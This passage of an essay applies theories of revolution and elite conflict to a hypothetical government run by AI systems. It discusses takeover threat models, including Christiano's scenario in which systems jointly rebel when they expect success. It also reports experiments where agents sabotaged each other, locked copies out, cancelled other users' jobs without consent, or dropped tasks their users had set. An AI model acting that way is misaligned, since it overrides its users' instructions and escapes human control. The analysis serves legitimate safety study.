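Goldstone's theory implies that a government of AI systems would avoid one of the main sources of rising political stress, which is growing competition for elite posts. Such a government could run more copies of a system when it needed more officials and switch them off when the work was done. It would have no younger sons to provide for and no disappointed graduates of its own.

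The political stress indicator multiplies popular, elite and fiscal pressures, so if elite pressure stays flat at a level above zero, the index still rises when another pressure grows. Popular pressure rises as wages fall relative to GDP per head. If automation cut the typical wage from 50 per cent of GDP per head to 5 per cent, popular pressure would rise tenfold, and so would the whole index if nothing else changed. But the same automation would take away people's main means of acting on their anger, because workers whom nobody needed could achieve little by striking.

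The fiscal part could produce the opposite result. A government funded by the output of its own machines might have no debt, and its score in Turchin's formula would then be zero, however poor and angry the population was. If the government employed no people at all, the score would be undefined, because the elite part of the formula divides by the number of government posts.

Goldstone's original theory, which requires all three pressures at once for a full crisis, is a better guide here than the formula. If the state has sound finances and the number of frustrated claimants isn't growing, his theory predicts hardship and perhaps riots, but not state breakdown.

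The takeover itself would be much more dangerous for the new rulers. Every minister, judge and general who lost a post to a machine would still want one, and so would the younger people who had trained to succeed them. These people would have contacts, experience and a shared grievance. Elite pressure would jump when AI systems took power and fall only as that generation aged and fewer people prepared for careers in government. On Goldstone's theory, the first years of unified AI rule would look more like England in 1640 than a stable order.

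### Protest without allies or wavering officials

If AI rulers acted as one, no faction among them would recruit protesters, no insider would send the protesters supplies, and no public quarrel would reveal weakness. Two of McAdam's four dimensions of political opportunity, elite divisions and elite allies, would therefore be missing.

Repression might weaken even if the rulers stayed united. A war could draw their machines away from a city, a fault could disable some of them, or the rulers could judge a protest harmless and let it continue. Their goals might limit how much force they used. They might even widen access to politics by setting up elected councils, for instance to learn what people wanted. Protesters would then be in a position like that of the runaway slaves at Palmares, who were safe only while the Portuguese army was busy elsewhere.

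Under the critics' theory, ordinary people have the largest role in revolutions involving human elites but the least power against AI rulers. Crowds can divide a government, as they did in Iran, if its officials fear for their future and its soldiers may have relatives among the protesters. AI rulers would have no such officials or soldiers, so even a crowd of millions might have nobody to win over.

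Surveillance could also stop the crowd from forming. In Kuran's example of ten people, adding 0.2 to the penalty for protest would make even the person most willing to protest wait for someone else to go first, so nobody would start. Rulers who could identify and punish every protester could raise the penalty by more than that, as long as people knew about it.

A protest could still succeed if the AI rulers' goals gave weight to human approval or ruled out killing. It would then work more like a petition than a threat, and the protesters would have little means of changing the goals it depended on.

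### How the argument could be wrong

All the evidence for these theories comes from states run by people. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the causes of instability change over time even among human states, and AI rulers would differ much more from the original cases. The inferences are most secure about things that human governments needed and AI rulers would not, such as soldiers willing to shoot. They are much weaker about how AI rulers would behave, because there are no historical examples.

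People might also resist long before such a government existed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop they describe makes the problem worse. He expects movements for and against AI, and differences between countries, to change the course of events. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that expectations of very powerful AI could cause before such AI arrived.

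Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance harder. People might still resist, however. While people still run the armies, companies and ministries, a dispute over AI could split the ruling elite as other disputes have, and a revolt at that stage would have the same opportunities as earlier revolts.

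That stage could be long. Forethought accepts that full automation "won't happen overnight". *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* cites a McKinsey estimate from November 2025 that existing technology could automate 57 per cent of American working hours, but says it is uncertain how soon robots will take over manual work. A single essential job that machines could not do would give the people who did it some power. If 3,000 technicians kept the data centres supplied with electricity, and nobody could replace them before the reserves ran out, they could threaten the government much as Iran's oil workers did. But the rulers could pay them very well to stay loyal. The technicians' power would help other people only if the technicians took those people's side.

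Rulers with robot armies may still need consent to control territory, even if they can win battles without it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, argues that robot soldiers may carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that a state's military strength may come to depend little on its popularity. One reader replied that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population, because saboteurs would make the resources too costly to use unless the rulers were willing to kill or displace nearly everyone nearby. Another answered that rulers would need much less cooperation once robots and raw materials mattered more to the economy than people did.

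The dispute depends largely on how much killing the rulers would accept. Human governments have often held back because they needed workers and could not be sure their soldiers would obey. AI rulers would have neither reason for restraint. The objection is therefore strong for a human government that wants to tax and employ its subjects, but it holds for AI rulers only if their goals rule out mass killing.

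Uniformity is another weakness. Forethought warns that if a single project's AI systems designed most of a country's military machines, those machines might share flaws. An attacker who found a few of these flaws could disable or capture most of the force at once. Forethought's report is about would-be dictators, but rebels or foreign enemies could exploit the same flaws, and an accident could expose them.

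If ten garrisons each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If they all run the same software and fail only through a shared flaw, the chance is 10 per cent. Both cases average one garrison failure a year, but with a shared flaw the failures all come at once. Mutinies in human armies usually spread from unit to unit, which gives a government time to bring in loyal troops. The sameness that helped AI rulers avoid a split could therefore make state breakdown more likely.

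### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from a case in which AI systems rule one country as a single body, use machines for nearly all work and enforcement, and have no human officials. Each row changes one of these features or adds another.

| Change | Theory most affected | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems rule the whole world | Skocpol | No foreign power can defeat them, so only an internal failure can break the state |
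| The state needs human workers in one essential industry | Skocpol, as revised for Iran | A strike can help to break the state without a split among the rulers |
| The AI rulers train people for government posts but create too few posts | Goldstone | Elite pressure can rise again, and disappointed candidates can organise a revolt |
| A living dictator commands the AI systems | Political opportunity | His human allies can quarrel over policy or the succession and look for popular support |
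| The AI rulers' goals forbid lethal force | Political opportunity | Protest becomes safer even though the rulers are united |
| Human police and soldiers enforce the rulers' orders | The critics | Crowds can again win over the people sent to stop them |

Whether the AI rulers relied on humans to enforce their orders would probably make the largest difference, since soldiers or police had defected in most of the successful uprisings that Izhogin and Korotayev studied. This would matter even if the rulers never disagreed. A united government that relied on human soldiers would be in much the same position as Bangladesh's in 2024, which fell the day after its generals decided not to shoot.

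World rule would mainly affect how long the order lasted. It would remove both the danger of foreign conquest and the example of other countries, which in Caplan's account demoralised the heirs of human dictators. The systems' shared technical flaws would remain, and if the order failed, there would be no other government to step in.

The table is still based on the assumption that the AI systems act as one. If they split into rival blocs, people might again find allies among their rulers, provided they still had something the blocs needed.

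## Whether ruling AI systems would stay united

A government run by ten million copies of one AI model might be far more united than any politburo, but one that grew out of the products of five companies and two hostile states might be much less so. No AI system has ever ruled, so writers on the subject argue mostly from how software works, economics and history.

### Why AI rulers might hold together

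Advanced models are expensive to train but cheap to copy, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The copies start out with the same abilities and roughly the same goals. AI rulers could fill every ministry with copies of one model, whereas human rulers have to recruit ministers who grew up in different families and owe favours to different people.

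Copies might also have little reason to compete for office. Human ministers want safety, income and posts for their relatives. If a system's only goal is some outcome in the world, it doesn't matter which copy gives the orders that achieve it. Copies would not age, so they would also avoid the succession struggles of human rulers.

Whether copies of an AI system would stay united depends on what their goals refer to. Two copies that both want a reliable power grid agree with each other, but two that each want to keep their own server running have opposed interests despite their identical programming. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, raised this possibility in an outline he posted for comment. He had not yet seen a strong argument that copies would automatically unite.

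AI systems might be better than people at trusting one another. In Svolik's account, dictators and their allies fight partly because each has to guess whether the other is keeping his word. An AI system might be able to read a rival's code, or run a copy of it to see what it would do. Hammond and colleagues list such mutual simulation and transparency among the research directions that could help agents trust each other. In the earlier example, the ally did better to strike if he thought the chance that the ruler was cheating was above one in three. If an inspection cut that chance to one in twenty, staying loyal would be worth 38.5 to him and a coup 30.

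AI systems would have difficulty inspecting each other, however, because a modern AI model is an enormous list of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the system will do in every new situation. A system could also show its rival one copy and run another. Even perfect inspection would remove only suspicion, so two systems seeking control of the same territory would still be in conflict.

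A reader commenting on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests that AI systems could merge their goals and become clones of one another, avoiding the usual problems of running a large organisation. On this view, a country that let its companies' AI systems merge would gain an advantage over countries that didn't, and the merging would continue until a single system ran its whole economy. Barnett replies that current systems cannot merge in this sense. Engineers combine models by directly changing their parameters, but he doubts that this reliably produces a system that pursues both sets of goals.

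### One coalition or many competitors

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Even if the copies were no cleverer than people, they could earn money, recruit human allies and build weapons. He did not think a balance of power between the AI systems of different companies and governments would protect people if the systems were willing to coordinate against humanity. That conditional claim is correct, but Karnofsky explicitly assumed that the systems would coordinate and left explaining why for later.

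In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) gave a reason to expect AI systems to act together. He described a future in which AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A system that rebelled alone would fail because the others would stop it or alert people. But systems produced in similar ways may share the same flaw, and then there are two stable situations. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or every system joins the takeover because it expects the others to join.

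Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup, and thought that a shock such as a war could tip the world from one situation to the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system gains 10 from joining a takeover that succeeds and loses 40 from joining one that fails. It will join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 80 per cent. If a war leaves people too busy to punish rebels properly and the loss falls to 10, it will join if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. Christiano described his conclusions as speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of per cent.

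His account resembles Kuran's theory of protest, with AI systems in place of citizens, and shows how the systems could act together without a long conspiracy. But it explains only how they might take power. After removing people from power, they might turn against each other, as the members of the French coalition did after it defeated the Crown in 1788.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would unite against people in the first place. Very clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. Hanson expects future power struggles to divide the world along other lines, with AI systems on several sides.

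Barnett takes a similar view. He notes that wealth, company revenue and national power are all very unequal, but that one person, firm or country rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He expects AI systems to get better at coordinating only gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could respond. He also argues that war is wasteful and risky, and that a powerful AI system would usually do better by trading with people under a system of law. In his outline, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent, and thought a takeover might be significantly more likely in the very long run.

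Critics of the outline replied that the losses from a war might look trivial compared with control of everything afterwards, and that systems with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly. Others point out that European colonial powers fought one another for centuries and still conquered peoples who had been their allies in those wars. This is a good reason to doubt that rivalry among AI systems would keep people safe. It also supports Hanson's main point, because the European powers never became a single government.

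### What could divide them

AI agents are systems that plan and act on their own, for example by writing and running code. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Only conflict resembles a split in a ruling elite, while miscoordination is closer to state breakdown.

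The most obvious source of conflict is that different systems serve different principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. Hammond and colleagues stress that even agents that serve their principals faithfully can conflict if the principals' interests diverge. If AI systems took power from two hostile states, they might inherit the hostility, along with separate armies and data centres, and so resemble Tilly's rival claimants from the start.

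New generations of models could divide even a single bloc. An AI ruler need not die, but it can become obsolete. If it builds a more capable successor, the successor may have different goals and no need for its predecessor, much as a dictator's chosen heir may not want to wait for power. If it doesn't build one, a rival bloc may do so first. A world government without rivals could avoid this dilemma by not building a successor, so the problem is worst where the rulers are already divided.

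The AI systems' goals may also diverge. Barnett points out that developers adjust copies of a model for different jobs, so the copies would differ even if they began as one. A copy that an army had trained for years to win battles might weigh risks very differently from one that ran hospitals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems could compare copies and correct any that had changed. This works as long as everybody accepts the same master copy and the same body to make the corrections. That body would then hold the most powerful position in the government. If two groups each claimed to have the true original, comparing the copies would not show which group was right.

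### How groups of AI agents behave

Recent experiments on groups of AI agents help answer whether agents that share a model act as one. None of them tests the broader question of political unity, because the agents held no power of their own and worked for short periods on tasks that people had set.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, one project manager and eight programmers, on the same jobs. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and the study tested five models from the AI company Anthropic. In one job, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so the job showed which goal they would sacrifice. Treatment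 cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models therefore did not reliably have smaller or larger gaps between teams and single agents.

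Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

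A government of copies might neglect a danger that any one copy would have dealt with alone. But the agents shared a goal and did not fight over it, so they had failed to coordinate rather than split. AI rulers could presumably adopt the same remedy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the problem of agents that serve different principals. It tested up to five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, acted for all the users, or each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

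| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. To get what they needed, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

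The coordinator also saw every user's request at once, so part of its advantage, but not all, came from better information. In another setting, agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar, and some patients' details arrived over several calls. Opus 5's teams missed some of these cases, but in 80 per cent of those they missed, one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Stricter instructions raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. Separate principals made the agents work badly together, but better rules could largely fix this. Paliskara and colleagues caution that systems which arise without a designer may have no such rules.

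Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment most like a political quarrel. Three copies of one model each received orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model. With two older models, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or did not end. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though some truces came only after a lockout.

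The older models' behaviour is good evidence that shared training does not guarantee unity, since the copies differed only in their orders. The truces suggest that more advanced systems may be better at ending such conflicts. But the stakes were low, and many of the successful truces included a request for a human to step in, which AI rulers would be unlikely to make. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers then dropped the task their user had given them. If rival AI blocs settled their conflicts this way, the losing bloc might abandon its human backers' goals.

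Agents can also behave alike without cooperating. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the group does best if everyone cooperates but each player can gain by betraying the others, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time and did worse as a result. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar result for traffic. Agents that shared a model reacted in the same way to a forecast about other drivers, and in one group of agents and people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

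Will Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy of an AI system misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. A government run by such copies might therefore change course all at once. Even an enormous change of this kind would not split the government, so people would have no faction to side with.

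### Would a split help people?

In the colonial empires, a quarrel among rulers helped their subjects either by distracting the rulers or by making them bid for the subjects' support. Distraction among AI rulers would help their subjects only if the subjects could take advantage of it. The runaway slaves of Palmares could do so because they grew their own food and had their own fighters. People who depended on automated farms and waterworks would first have to keep themselves alive, and then seize something important, such as a power station they knew how to run.

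Human organisers might also have very little time to act. In Anthropic's test, most conflicts between copies of the newer models were over within two hours. A war between AI governments would be far larger, but if its decisive phase lasted only days, organisers could hardly keep up. Iran's revolution took more than a year from the first shootings in Qom to the fall of the monarchy.

Soon after a takeover, people might have a good deal to offer AI factions bidding for their help, including skilled manual work, control of important sites and knowledge of how old equipment works. Later they might have nothing to offer. If the land needed to feed 1,000 people could instead hold solar panels for machines that did the work of 10,000, a faction fighting for survival would gain more by taking the land than by hiring the people.

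A faction might also side with people because its goals included their welfare, and people would then not have to offer it anything. This is probably the best reason to hope for a split. It resembles Christiano's description of the period before a takeover, when well-behaved systems keep the others in check. Whether such a faction existed would depend on how its developers had trained it, and by then people could no longer change that training.

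A split among ruling AI systems might instead only harm people. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a catastrophic failure of bargaining between several AI systems is itself an existential risk. Torges also argues that aligning each system with its principal would not reduce the risk enough, and that developers cannot safely leave the problem for the systems to solve. Human armies have often spared farmers because they needed the harvest, but AI factions might destroy farms, power lines and cities without losing anything they needed.

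Whether people should hope for a split therefore depends on what would happen to them without one. Suppose a split had a one-in-ten chance of freeing them and a three-in-ten chance of killing them. They would be better off with united AI rulers if they expected a tolerable life under them, but a split would be an improvement if they expected those rulers to exterminate them anyway.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

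One essay on AI takeover cites medieval Egypt as a precedent. The sultans of the Ayyubid dynasty bought boys from abroad, most of them Turkic, and trained them for ten to fifteen years as elite soldiers. These Mamluks converted to Islam, and the sultan then freed them and granted them income from land. To stop them from building up power, the rules barred their sons from becoming Mamluks and returned their land to the state when they died. In 1249 a crusade invaded Egypt while Sultan al-Salih was dying, and his Mamluks defeated it. His heir then threatened to purge their senior officers, and the Mamluks killed him in May 1250. Mamluks ruled Egypt for the next 267 years.

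The essay compares the training of slave-soldiers to that of AI systems, and concludes that initial loyalty does not guarantee later loyalty. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is drawn from a coup that succeeded. The Ottoman sultans also relied on slave-soldiers, the Janissaries, who deposed several sultans but never replaced the dynasty.

Turchin considers the Mamluk regime extremely stable against internal shocks. The Mamluks' numbers depended on how many slaves they bought, so they had no surplus of heirs competing for posts. Their regime survived the Black Death and fell only to the Ottoman army. AI rulers would also have the advantage of no surplus heirs.

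The Mamluks were divided. They had 47 sultans, who lasted less than six years on average, and each new sultan replaced his predecessor's senior men with his own. In 1254, only four years after their coup, the sultan Aybak had the leader of al-Salih's old regiment killed, and many of its members fled to Syria. Yet Mamluk rule survived more than two and a half centuries of splits without being overthrown by a popular revolt. The factions fought over which Mamluk should rule but agreed that the ruler should be a Mamluk. Ruling AI systems could be just as divided and give people just as little opportunity to overthrow them.

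The Mamluk analogy fails in several ways. Mamluk factions formed around the masters who had bought and trained them, which might have a parallel among systems from different developers but not among copies of one model. The Mamluks needed slave traders to supply each new generation, while AI systems could copy themselves. The Mamluks also shared a religion with most of their subjects, and their sons joined Egyptian society as free Muslims. Above all, every Mamluk faction needed Egypt's peasants alive and working, while AI rulers might not need their subjects at all.
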